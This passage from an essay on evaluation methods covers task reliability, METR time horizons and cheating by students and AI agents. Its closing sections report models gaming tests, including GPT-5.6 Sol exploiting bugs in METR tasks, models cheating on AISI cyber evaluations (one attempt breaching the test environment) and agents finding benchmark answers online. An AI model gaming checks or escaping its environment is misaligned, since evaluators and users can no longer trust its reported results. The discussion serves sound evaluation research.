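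GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that involves no user, but early reactions to it suggest that strong models can still be hard to work with. TecStudio reports complaints that it interrupted long tasks with strange questions, gave answers that were hard to interpret and repeated steps in loops. Mowshowitz finds it able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. These are anecdotes, mostly about work outside medicine. Earlier reviews were more favourable, which an OpenAI employee attributed partly to changes made just before release, after some testers had already tried the model.

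### Choosing what to score

In most of these cases, evaluators should score everything that will take part in the work and vary only what the decision is about. A hospital hiring one analyst to work alone should test her alone, but if it is hiring an established team of four, it should use the team's score, and it doesn't much matter who contributed what.

For AI, the rule gives different units for different decisions:

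| Decision | What to score | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Did a new training method improve a model? | the model in a fixed scaffold | the training method |
| Which model should go into a company's own software? | each model in that software | the model |
| Which finished coding agent should a company buy? | each model with its maker's scaffold | the whole product |
| Should a health service offer patients a chatbot? | the chatbot with members of the public | chatbot or usual sources |
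| Could a model help someone carry out a cyberattack? | the model with the best scaffold and user an attacker might plausibly have | access to the model |

By this rule, the standard ARC-AGI-3 score suits the first decision, and the adapted score is closer to what the third needs. For the second, neither score can replace running the models in the company's own software, which may keep more of their reasoning than the standard setup does or less than OpenAI's setup does.

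Tests with users are slow and expensive, so an evaluator may want to test the model alone first. For a chatbot meant for patients, this can rule a model out. If it can't recognise a stroke from a complete description, a patient with no medical training is unlikely to make up for that. A model that passes still needs to be tested with patients. For a tool meant for doctors, failing may not rule the model out, since a doctor might catch its mistakes and still benefit from its suggestions.

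The cyberattack case is the hardest because attackers can build their own scaffold and keep improving it after the evaluation ends. OpenAI almost tripled Sol's score on the public games by changing two settings, without changing the model. A regulator who had tested a model's hacking ability with a scaffold that retained as little information as the original one could have declared the model safe based on a score that was far too low. For decisions like this, the evaluator should try several strong scaffolds and treat the best result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

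## Deciding how many tasks to set

Even with sensible tools, a fair time limit and the right helpers, the hospital report is only one task. Long tasks take a lot of work to write, attempt and mark, so a test made of them usually contains only a few, and the scores depend heavily on which ones are chosen. This is the main technical objection to projects. How serious it is depends on how much candidates' results vary from task to task, which researchers have measured for both people and agents.

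### Splitting up the variation in scores

Suppose Ines and Karl, two of the invented candidates from the first section, each do two projects:

| | Hospital records | Crop yields | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Karl | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Average | 80 | 70 | 75 |

An employer who sets only the hospital project will think Ines is 20 points better than Karl, and one who sets only the crop project will think the reverse. Ines's 90 on the hospital project consists of the overall average of 75, plus five points because that project is easier than average, plus ten because it suits her. Those ten points are called a person-by-task interaction. Her general ability adds nothing, because she and Karl have the same average across the two projects.

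Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, does the same for whole groups. It treats a score as one sample from all the scores a candidate could have had with other tasks, with other graders or on other occasions. Researchers give a group several tasks, have several graders mark them, and split the variance of the scores (the average squared distance from the mean) by source. Some of the variance comes from differences between people, because some people do better throughout. Some comes from hard tasks, strict graders or a hot afternoon, which affect everyone. The rest comes from interactions, such as when a task suits one person, a grader likes one person's style, or one person has a bad day.

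Write V(p) for the variance between people, V(pt) for the person-by-task interaction, V(pg) for the person-by-grader interaction and V(e) for whatever is left over. If everyone does the same *k* tasks and the same *g* graders mark them all, the reliability of the ranking is

*R* = V(p) / [V(p) + V(pt)/*k* + V(pg)/*g* + V(e)/(*k* × *g*)]

A task that is hard for everyone lowers all the scores equally without changing their order, so its difficulty doesn't appear in the formula. Difficulty does matter if the evaluator wants to know candidates' level, so the formula for the reliability of the level has extra terms in the denominator for the variance between tasks, graders and combinations of the two. This reliability can't be higher than the reliability of the order. The square root of *R* is the correlation between candidates' scores and their average scores over every possible task and grader.

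### How many tasks people need

The classic measurements come from *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993), which applied the theory to three school studies and two military ones. Schoolchildren did hands-on work, such as finding out which paper towel soaks up the most water or why the fish in a lake are dying. Navy machinists worked in a ship's engine room, and Marine riflemen did tasks such as setting up a helicopter landing zone and performing CPR.

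| Group | Person-by-task share of variance | Reliability of order, one task | Tasks for .80, order | Reliability of level, one task | Tasks for .80, level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, 50 children | 82% | .15 | 23 | .15 | 23 |
| Mathematics, 105 children | 49% | .21 | 15 | .18 | 18 |
| California science test, 120 children | 48% | .32 | 8 | .29 | 10 |
| Navy, 26 machinists | 60% | .19 | 17 | .14 | 25 |
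| Marines, 150 riflemen | 55% | .12 | 35 | .09 | 40 |

The last column is calculated from the column before it, and the other figures are from Shavelson and colleagues. In every group, the person-by-task interaction was the largest source of error. A single task gave a very poor ranking, even though it took a child about as long as a dozen multiple-choice questions might.

The number of tasks comes from the formula above. In these studies the person-by-grader interaction was zero or negligible, so with one grader practically all the error shrinks in proportion to the number of tasks. Call the total error for a single task E. The reliability of one task is then *R*₁ = V(p) / (V(p) + E), which means that E/V(p) = (1 − *R*₁)/*R*₁. Replacing E with E/*k* gives the reliability of *k* tasks:

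*Rₖ* = *kR*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*₁)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which also gave the reliability of the law students' average grades. Solving it for *k* gives

*k* = [*Rₖ* / (1 − *Rₖ*)] × [(1 − *R*₁) / *R*₁]

For the science study, a target of .80 makes the first bracket 4, and a single-task reliability of .15 makes the second 5.67. Their product is 22.7, so the test needs 23 tasks. The formula matches the reported numbers for the other groups to within one task, except for the Marines. Their reliability of .12 implies 29 tasks, but the reported number is 35, so either the .12 or the 35 is probably wrong.

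Adding a second grader would have made almost no difference to the reliability in the science study. Differences between the people tested account for about 15% of the variance, the person-by-task interaction for 82% and everything else for about 3%. Doubling the tasks raises the reliability from .15 to 15 / (15 + 85/2), or .26. Doubling the graders can at best halve the 3%, which leaves the reliability at .15. These graders had detailed marking schemes, though, and agreement is harder to get on open-ended work.

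Supporters of hands-on tests replied that the subjects were too broad, or that the tasks weren't similar enough to each other. In response, Shavelson and colleagues pointed to a science task in which children worked out what was inside six sealed boxes by connecting a circuit to each. Although the boxes were similar, different children did well on different ones. The researchers also argued that more uniform tasks would represent the subject less well, which defeats the purpose of a realistic test.

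The figures are rough, since the science study used only two experiments for this analysis and the mathematics study only three tasks. But the same pattern appeared among children and soldiers doing quite different work. A school can manage ten California tasks of 15 minutes each, which take two and a half hours, but 23 projects of three days each would take a student 69 working days.

### The same task on another day

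Critics later pointed out that most of these studies gave each task only once. If a child does badly on the paper towels task in May, the task may not suit her, or she may have done it badly only that day and would do it well in October. A study that gives each task once can't separate these two effects, and reports their sum as the person-by-task interaction.

Shavelson and colleagues had data on 26 children who did the same two experiments in May and again in October, so they could separate a child's aptitude for a particular task from inconsistency on that task. The person-by-task interaction accounted for 32% of the variance, and the interaction of person, task and occasion for 59%. Much of what looked like aptitude for particular tasks was therefore inconsistency on the same task, though the split is uncertain with only 26 children and two tasks. Using very similar tasks doesn't help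 if children are inconsistent even on identical ones, but setting more tasks reduces both effects.

For agents, another run is the counterpart of another occasion, and only the budget limits the number of runs. METR launches six independent runs of each task. The variance in GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, described earlier, can be roughly split in the same way. Its results were mixed on a third of those tasks. If it succeeded half the time on them, two thirds of the variance was between tasks and one third between runs of the same task. Compared with running each task once, unlimited runs of every task would then narrow the margin of error on its average by 18%, while doubling the number of tasks would narrow it by 29%. Agents seem to be more consistent between runs than the children were between occasions, and repeated runs are a poor substitute for new tasks.

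### Hands-on tasks and short answers for the same children

The science study also compared test formats, which is the closest this research comes to comparing exams with projects. All 186 children were tested on the same two topics in four ways: observers watched them do the experiments, graders marked their notebooks, and the children did simulated experiments on a computer and answered short questions on paper.

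Out of six points, the children averaged 3.35 when observed, 3.21 on their notebooks, 3.90 on the computer and 1.85 on the short questions. As a measure of how well children can do an experiment, the short questions gave scores that were far too low. The methods also agreed only moderately on how the children ranked. The average correlation between two methods was .42, and Shavelson and colleagues concluded that methods "do not converge".

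That conclusion seems too strong. Their published variances are 0.84 for differences between children, 0.70 for the child-by-task interaction, 0.14 for child-by-method and 1.30 for the remainder. With two tasks, the expected correlation is

0.84 / (0.84 + 0.70/2 + 0.14 + 1.30/2) = .42

With very many tasks, the terms divided by the number of tasks approach zero and the correlation rises to 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.14), or .86. Most of the disagreement between methods came from having only two tasks. The .86 may overstate how well the short questions agree with the other methods, because observers and notebooks recorded the same experiments and were bound to agree with each other. Still, when exams and projects rank people differently, researchers have to rule out a shortage of tasks before attributing the difference to the format. The gap in average scores would remain however many tasks the children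 did.

### Agents, tasks and scaffolds

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied generalizability theory to 22 agent benchmarks. Nine came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of 54 models working in 13 scaffolds on jobs such as fixing software, browsing websites and handling airline bookings. (A model run at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two.) The other 13 came from the Harbor Index, a smaller collection used to check the main results.

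In their formula, models take the place of people, and scaffolds roughly take the place of graders. The reliability of a ranking of models is the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and three kinds of error. The first is the model-by-task interaction, which shrinks as tasks are added. The second is the model-by-scaffold interaction, which arises because a scaffold can suit one model better than another, and it shrinks as scaffolds are added. The third is the remaining error, which shrinks as either tasks or scaffolds are added.

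Setting more tasks can't remove the error from scaffolds. Suppose the model-by-scaffold variance is as large as the variance between models. With one scaffold, the reliability can't exceed 1 / (1 + 1), or .50, however many tasks are set. With four scaffolds, the limit is 1 / (1 + 1/4), or .80.

In the nine leaderboard benchmarks, reliability depended on whether the evaluator was ranking complete systems or models alone. It ranged from .935 to .994 for complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, and from .148 to .841 for models alone. A company choosing between finished coding agents can therefore trust the order on one of these benchmarks fairly well, at least for tasks like the benchmark's own, but a researcher often can't trust the same list as a ranking of models.

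Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability for models by at most .097. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, reliability would have risen from .148 to .153. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks match under two different scaffolds. Their estimates ranged from .151 on Online-Mind2Web to .852 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce results from scientific papers. Changing the scaffold tended to change which tasks an agent solved, sometimes without changing its total.

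The low figures are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The interval for Online-Mind2Web's .151 runs from .004 to .577. The scaffolds also weren't selected at random. Most benchmarks paired a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark, and two general-purpose ones might agree better.

Using more benchmarks improved reliability more than using more tasks. With the same total number of tasks, spreading them over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability for models from about .44 to .75. Running the full set cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of about .71. To check their pooled estimates, Hardy and colleagues compared them with four outside benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings averaged .79 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with .46 for a simple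 average of scores, although three of the four comparisons covered only six or seven models.

### What carries over from people to agents

One study found that tests need many more tasks and the other that more tasks hardly help, mainly because they started with different numbers of tasks. The leaderboard benchmarks have between 33 and 307 tasks, while the school studies had a handful. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a 50-task benchmark that ranks systems with a reliability of .94 would have a reliability of only .61 with five tasks and .24 with one, which is within the range for schoolchildren. The finding that a few tasks rank people poorly therefore probably holds for agents too, and it applies to the long tests, which have few tasks.

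The advice to put all resources into adding tasks doesn't carry over to AI models, because a model can work in many scaffolds and each may change how models rank. The closest equivalent in the human studies is a change of method, and the child-by-method interaction was small.

The results of both studies also depend on who took the test. Reliability measures how large the differences between candidates are relative to the error, so it falls when candidates perform similarly. Nearly all of the 26 children tested twice did well, and the reliability of their scores for a single task on one occasion was .04. Similarly, a benchmark that reliably separates this year's best model from one three years old may not be able to rank this year's top five. Test makers therefore have to estimate a benchmark's reliability again for each new group of models.

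A set of tasks that ranks people or agents reliably may not measure their levels reliably. In the California data, with 100 children tested in each school, five tasks were enough to rank the schools with a reliability of .80, but measuring each school's level equally well took 12. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks. An evaluator therefore needs more tasks to determine whether an agent has passed a danger threshold than to determine which of two agents is better.

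### Few tasks at the long end

METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, and its results show how quickly the supply of tasks runs out. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. With the smaller suite, METR (2026) had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The larger suite brought the top of the interval down from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

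But only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Models soon reached that length. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the slope of its success curve is 1, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model would complete 35% of 16-hour tasks at the bottom of this interval and 77% at the top. A company could reasonably give it such work if it completed 77% of the tasks, but not if it completed 35%.

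Five tasks are too few to estimate an agent's success rate precisely. If an agent completes three, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. METR's interval is narrower only because its curve is also fitted to results from shorter tasks, and the interval is valid only if the curve has the right shape.

The suite's 228 tasks provide less independent evidence than 228 unrelated tasks would. Nguyen and Fithian note that the tasks belong to 79 families, and that tasks in the same family tend to have similar results. METR's original analysis gives large families less weight for this reason.

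The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had to use an expert's estimate instead of measured times for 29% of the suite, and only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times. People typically make about four attempts at each task, so timing a 16-hour task properly takes some 64 hours of skilled labour, and more if some attempts fail.

The speed of progress seems much better established than the level that any one model has reached, because it depends less on the human times being accurate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in the human times and found that the intervals around horizons widened by 14%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would change by a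 factor of 2.3. Yet the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The estimated speed could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler had no data to test for this.

METR (2026) reports that the larger suite was already nearly saturated by February, and the organisation has since added far longer tasks. Saturation is likely to return as models improve, because each doubling of the time horizon doubles the cost of timing a person on a new task.

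Measuring high reliability also takes many tasks. A company that needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time would like to know its 99% horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds that often. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs the agent to complete about 300 different tasks of that length without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because it would take many more tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

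### Twenty long tasks or four hundred short ones

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well agents do three-day projects, and can pay for 480 hours of skilled work to check that each task is possible. If a three-day task takes a person 24 working hours, the money covers 20 of them. It would also cover 400 tasks of 72 minutes each. (Writing 400 tasks may well cost more than writing 20, but leave that aside.)

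We start with how well each test ranks the agents, and assume that one task of either length has a reliability of .20, which is roughly typical of the human studies. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of .83 for the 20 long tasks and .99 for the 400 short ones. The short test is more reliable, but it ranks agents on 72-minute tasks. How well it ranks them on three-day projects depends on the correlation between agents' true abilities at the two lengths, labelled *c* in the table. The other columns show how closely each test's scores would follow true ability at three-day projects. The last column is for a test that combines both lengths, with the two scores weighted to follow that ability as closely as possible.

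| *c* | 20 long tasks | 400 short tasks | 10 long and 200 short |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .91 | .50 | .86 |
| .70 | .91 | .70 | .88 |
| .90 | .91 | .90 | .93 |
| .95 | .91 | .95 | .95 |

The long tasks score √.83, or .91, whatever *c* is. The short tasks score *c* × √.99, which is higher only if *c* is above about .92. If the evaluator could run only five long tasks, these would score .75, and the short tasks would score higher whenever *c* was above .75. An evaluator can't find out *c* from short tasks alone, which is a good reason to use the mixed test. It is best or tied for best when *c* is high, and scores only slightly below the best option when *c* is low.

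Suppose an agent completes 360 of the 400 short tasks, a success rate of 90%, give or take three points. To forecast its success rate on tasks 20 times as long, the evaluator has to assume a slope for the success curve. The range of slopes that researchers have found for METR's tasks gives forecasts from 17% to 47%. If the evaluator instead sets the 20 long tasks and the agent completes six, the 95% interval for its success rate on them is 12% to 54%.

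The long test's range is wider, even though the evaluator has spent the whole budget on it. But more long tasks would narrow that range, while more short tasks would leave the slope just as uncertain. The forecast from short tasks also fails if the curve bends between 72 minutes and three days, which only long tasks can reveal. OpenAI's o3, for example, succeeded on eight-hour research tasks more than twice as often as its curve would have predicted.

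One success is enough to show that an agent can carry out a three-day cyberattack at all. An agent that would succeed on 10% of such tasks has an 88% chance of completing at least one of 20, but only a 41% chance of completing at least one of five. If an agent fails all 20, that is some reassurance, but an agent with a true success rate of up to about 14% could still plausibly fail them all.

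## Detecting copied answers and exploited graders

All of these calculations treat a success as the candidate's own work. An invigilator can more or less guarantee this in an exam hall, but a student writes the hospital report unsupervised and could copy a friend's code or buy the whole report. An agent might find the answer online or satisfy the grader without doing the task. Cheating of this kind inflates scores, and it can also make the ranking wrong if some candidates gain more from it than others.

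### The same people with and without supervision

Before chatbots, people scored only slightly higher on ability tests when unsupervised. *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) pooled 49 studies with 100,434 people and found that unsupervised scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The gap was smaller on tests with answers that are hard to find online, which suggests that much of it came from looking up answers.

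Only five of the studies, with 1,280 people in total, provided evidence on whether people ranked in the same order with and without supervision. Their supervised and unsupervised scores correlated at .58, which Steger and colleagues regard as a considerable change in rank. But scores on two supervised tests don't correlate perfectly either, so the .58 has to be compared with the correlation between those.

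*Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (Chan and Ahn, 2023) compares students' scores on supervised and unsupervised exams. In spring 2020, the pandemic forced a large American university to move its exams online halfway through the semester. Almost 2,000 students in 18 courses took supervised exams first and unsupervised ones later, and their scores on the two correlated at .59. In semesters when all exams were supervised, scores from the two halves correlated at .74. If the online exams were as reliable as the supervised ones, the attenuation formula from the section on time limits gives a true correlation of .59/.74, or about .80. For the nine courses with data from both kinds of semester, the corrected figure is .63/.74, or .85, and the difference between .63 and .74 could be due to chance. The lack of supervision therefore seems to have changed the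 students' ranking a little, though the pandemic alone could have done that.

Newton (2023), in *The validity of unproctored online exams is undermined by cheating*, objected that such exams are too insecure for their scores to be meaningful. Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Reply to Newton*, accepted that online scores were about 5% higher, or 0.40 standard deviations, but pointed out that two courses had allowed notes and eight had given students a longer period to take the exam. They also argued that the average hardly matters because a lecturer can move the grade boundaries, though that doesn't help anyone who needs to know students' absolute level rather than their rank order.

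Chan and Ahn also concluded that cheating was either uncommon or ineffective. They reasoned that weak students have the most to gain from it, so supervised scores should predict online scores less well at the bottom of the class, and they found no sign of this. But cheating unrelated to ability wouldn't produce that pattern. If 40% of students cheated, regardless of ability, and each gained one standard deviation, the average would rise by 0.40 and the variance by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so a correlation of .74 would fall to .74/√1.24, or .66. This is close to what Chan and Ahn found, so their data are compatible with a great deal of cheating. Even with that much cheating, online scores could still rank students in roughly the same order as supervised scores.

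In some settings, unsupervised testing does not even inflate scores. *Comparing Proctored and Unproctored Cognitive Ability Testing in High‐Stakes Personnel Selection* (Norrøne and Nordmo, 2025) reports on 537 candidates for the Norwegian Armed Forces who took reasoning tests both at home and under supervision. The home test agreed with the supervised tests about as well as the supervised tests agreed with each other, and its scores were not inflated. Answers to reasoning questions are hard to look up, and candidates who expect a supervised test later have less reason to cheat at home.

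### Bought assignments

Long assignments are easier to outsource than exams because students have time to pay someone. In *Does authentic assessment assure academic integrity?*, Ellis, van Haeringen and colleagues found that students routinely outsource authentic tasks too, although many educators believe such tasks prevent it, perhaps because a realistic, personal task is harder for a stranger to do. They rated 221 orders placed on essay-writing websites and 198 assignments that universities had caught students outsourcing on five features of authenticity, including resemblance to real work and complexity. Students had routinely outsourced tasks with none, some and all of these features.

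The fact that students buy answers to authentic tasks refutes the claim that such tasks guarantee honest work, but not the weaker claim that they reduce cheating. Suppose universities set 100 authentic tasks and 900 others, and students buy answers to five of the authentic tasks and 90 of the others. Students would then have outsourced 5% of the authentic tasks and 10% of the rest. Researchers can't calculate these rates from a list of purchases alone, because it doesn't include how many tasks of each kind universities set.

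*Detecting contract cheating* (2020) warns that exams "are not inherently secure" and that staff are more practised at noticing cheating in written work, so a low number of detected cases in exams may partly mean that more cheating goes unnoticed.

### Take-home work since ChatGPT

Chatbots made outsourcing free and almost instant. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this worked with GPT-4, which is now long out of date. The researchers created 33 fake psychology students at the University of Reading and submitted 63 unedited GPT-4 answers to online exams in five modules. Markers, who didn't know about the study, failed to detect 94% of them. The AI answers scored about half a grade boundary higher than the real students' answers. Some real students may have used AI too, so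 GPT-4's lead over unaided students could have been larger.

Detection software is an unreliable remedy. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. A 2026 test of four detectors found that false alarms were rare, but the researchers still advised against using a detector as the only evidence in serious cases.

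A programming course at Purdue University saves each student's code every time the student tests it. *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) checked these saved versions for techniques the course hadn't taught and for signs of pasting, such as 30 or more new lines added at a rate of at least 15 lines a minute. After reviewing the suspicious cases by hand, staff flagged 45.7% of the 584 students who took the first midterm in spring 2026. The flagged students averaged 61.9% on supervised exams, compared with 73.5% for the others.

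The correlation between the signs of AI use and supervised exam scores changed over the years:

| Spring semester | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 2020 | .16 |
| 2022 and 2023 | near zero |
| 2024 | −.24 |
| 2025 | −.45 |
| 2026 | −.54 |

Weak students may rely on AI more, or students may learn less because they rely on it. In either case, the students who got the most help on their homework could do the least alone. Chan and Ahn looked for this pattern in 2020 and didn't find it. This kind of cheating hides differences in ability more than any other.

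If students copy their homework answers, their homework scores may stop predicting their exam results. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) reports that homework and midterm scores correlated at about .50 in business calculus, between .19 and .29 in a more advanced calculus course, and at −.18 in one linear algebra class. It attributes the low figures to AI. But the courses differ in other ways, and when nearly everyone gets full marks on homework, the scores can't correlate strongly with exam results even if students did the work themselves.

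The most extreme case is a course at Brown University in spring 2026. The professor, Roberto Serrano, set a take-home midterm that students had promised to do without books, then made the final a supervised exam. Of the 86 students, 27 dropped the course or skipped the final. Topaz and Bahl analysed the scores of the other 59, whose average fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final. The correlation between the two scores was .06. With 59 students, a true correlation of up to about .3 could produce that figure by chance. Topaz and Bahl would expect a true correlation of .4 to .7, too high to produce it by chance, if the drop were due to nerves, a harder final or more time at home.

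Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI. Topaz and Bahl agree that midterm results had little relation to how students did on the final, but point out that this could also happen if the final covered very different material. The scores aren't enough to determine which explanation is right or which students cheated. If widespread cheating was the cause, the midterm was useless for ranking students, but if the material was different, the midterm may have been a good test of what it covered.

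Take-home and supervised exams can produce different results even without AI. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a compulsory course in which 18.4% of students failed after a supervised exam replaced a take-home one that allowed AI. In the four previous years, between 2.1% and 5.7% had failed. But those years start in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't be the whole reason that so few students failed the take-home exam. The same review describes a randomised trial that better isolates the effect of AI. Almost 1,000 school pupils in Türkiye practised mathematics, and those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems but 17% worse on an exam without it. Their practice scores overstated what they could do unaided and ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

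Studies of whole universities find smaller effects. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) covers more than 500,000 grades at a Texas university. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with a lot of writing and coding, and by more where homework counted for more. The average grade rose by 0.12 points. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no robust effect at the University of Michigan and ruled out an average rise above 0.11 points on a four-point scale. Earlier test scores predicted grades about as well as before, even in courses with a lot of unsupervised work.

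The two studies define exposure to AI differently, but they disagree more about whether the effect matters than about its size. Course grades also combine homework with exams, which hides much of any change in homework grades. Michigan's lecturers had also been moving back towards supervised work, and other universities are doing the same. Topaz and Bahl report that Princeton's scheduled take-home finals fell from 168 to 49 in a year. Omnibus, Aarhus University's newspaper, reports that one department there has almost entirely dropped take-home exams of three to seven days.

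Well-designed projects that allow AI may still rank students accurately. In *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (2025), scores on linked projects that allowed AI correlated with supervised exam scores at .925, compared with .671 for short knowledge checks. But .925 is far above the .74 that Chan and Ahn found between two sets of supervised exams, so other courses should try the design before anyone relies on it.

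### A hiring test that allowed AI

An employer can prevent cheating with AI by permitting its use, as Anthropic did when it hired engineers to make its software run faster. Applicants had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, using their own tools and any AI they liked. More than 1,000 people took the test, which helped Anthropic hire dozens of them. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026) explains why this approach stopped working.

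In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 produced a better solution than almost any applicant had managed in four hours. Hume found where the model began to struggle, started the new version of the test there, and cut the time limit to two hours. This worked for several months. Then Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best two-hour result by a human, who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model, so an applicant's best strategy was now to let Claude do the test.

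The scores on Anthropic's hiring test became useless without any applicant having to break a rule. Anthropic's engineers work with AI, so it was reasonable to score applicants on what they produced with it, but in two hours they could no longer improve on what Claude could do alone. They could still add something with more time, since the best human solution without a time limit was well ahead of Claude's. Testing that ability realistically would take far longer than most applicants would accept.

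Colleagues suggested banning AI, but Hume wanted applicants to work as they would on the job. A harder problem based on real work at Anthropic also failed, because Claude could draw on what engineers had written about similar problems. Hume then chose puzzles that use a tiny, strange instruction set, unlike anything in the job, and Opus 4.5 did badly on them. Hume regrets that the test is less realistic, writing that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". The new test has more separate problems, which should make its scores more reliable. Hume says early scores match the quality of applicants' past work but gives no figures. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better on these puzzles.

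### Three time horizons for one model

When the candidate is an agent, cheating usually means getting credit without doing the task, since it can't mean getting help from a model. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It normally counts runs with cheating as failures, but this time it also calculated the horizon with those runs excluded and with them counted as successes.

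The last column below gives the chance of completing a 40-hour task if the slope of the success curve is 1. These figures are not METR's.

| Runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Chance on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 22% |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 64% |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given | over 87% |

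A smaller example shows why each rule can give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. We want to know how often it would have succeeded if it couldn't cheat.

Counting the four runs as failures gives a success rate of 30%, which is right only if the agent would have failed all four without cheating. If it could have done any of them properly, and cheated perhaps because that was quicker, 30% is too low. Counting them as successes gives 70%, which is too high unless the agent would have succeeded in all four without cheating.

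Dropping the four runs gives three successes out of six, or 50%. This assumes that the agent would have done as well in the dropped runs as in the others. If it mostly cheats when it is stuck, it would probably have done worse in the dropped runs, and 50% is too high. Dropping runs also discards data. For Sol, it left several of METR's few long tasks with none, which is why the upper end of its interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

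If the evaluator catches every case of cheating, the true figure in the example must lie between 30% and 70%. But if one of the three successes counted as honest was an undetected cheat, even 30% could be too high, so marking cheating as failure doesn't guarantee a minimum. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, which probably made cheating easier to spot, but an evaluator can't know how much it has missed.

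The choice of rule could also affect how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos if cheating counts as failure. An estimate of 71 or 270 hours would seem to put Sol far ahead of both, but METR counted the other models' cheating as failure too, so a fair comparison would require rescoring them all by the same rule.

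METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research, so the test meant to measure Sol's level contributed little to that conclusion. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

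How to score cheating depends partly on what the result will be used to decide. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because code that only satisfies a checker is no use to it. A regulator who wants to know what a model could do for a determined user should worry more that this rule may hide tasks the model could have solved honestly. In a test of hacking ability, breaking into the evaluator's own system may even demonstrate the skill being tested.

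The problem extends beyond Sol. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed cybersecurity evaluations and found that every model tried to cheat in some of them, with no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried. One attempt went beyond the test environment and set off a security alert, but did no damage.

Evaluators of AI can close a loophole and run the same model on the same task again, with no memory of the earlier attempt. This remedy wasn't available at Brown, where students could drop the course and would remember the first test. METR believes that prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often models cheat, so clearer rules may also help. Some loopholes are faults in the automatic tests that grade the work, and fixing these is part of grading.

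### Answers on the open web

Agents with web access have also found answers to benchmark questions online. This may not break any rule, because the evaluator gave them a search tool and told them to use it. Looking up a statistical method for the hospital report is part of the job, but finding a finished report on the same data isn't, because a real hospital wouldn't need an analyst if that report existed.

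Suppose an agent can solve a share *p* of the questions by itself and finds published answers to a share *s* of them, regardless of their difficulty. Its score will be

*p* + *s* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose an agent can solve 50% of a test's questions and finds answers to 10% online, half of them to questions it could already solve. It scores 55%, which beats a better agent that can solve 53% but finds no answers. Evaluators can block pages that discuss the test, as the testers of Claude Mythos Preview did for Humanity's Last Exam, but copies may exist elsewhere. Evaluators can also read the record of each search, or compare scores on published questions with scores on new ones of similar difficulty.

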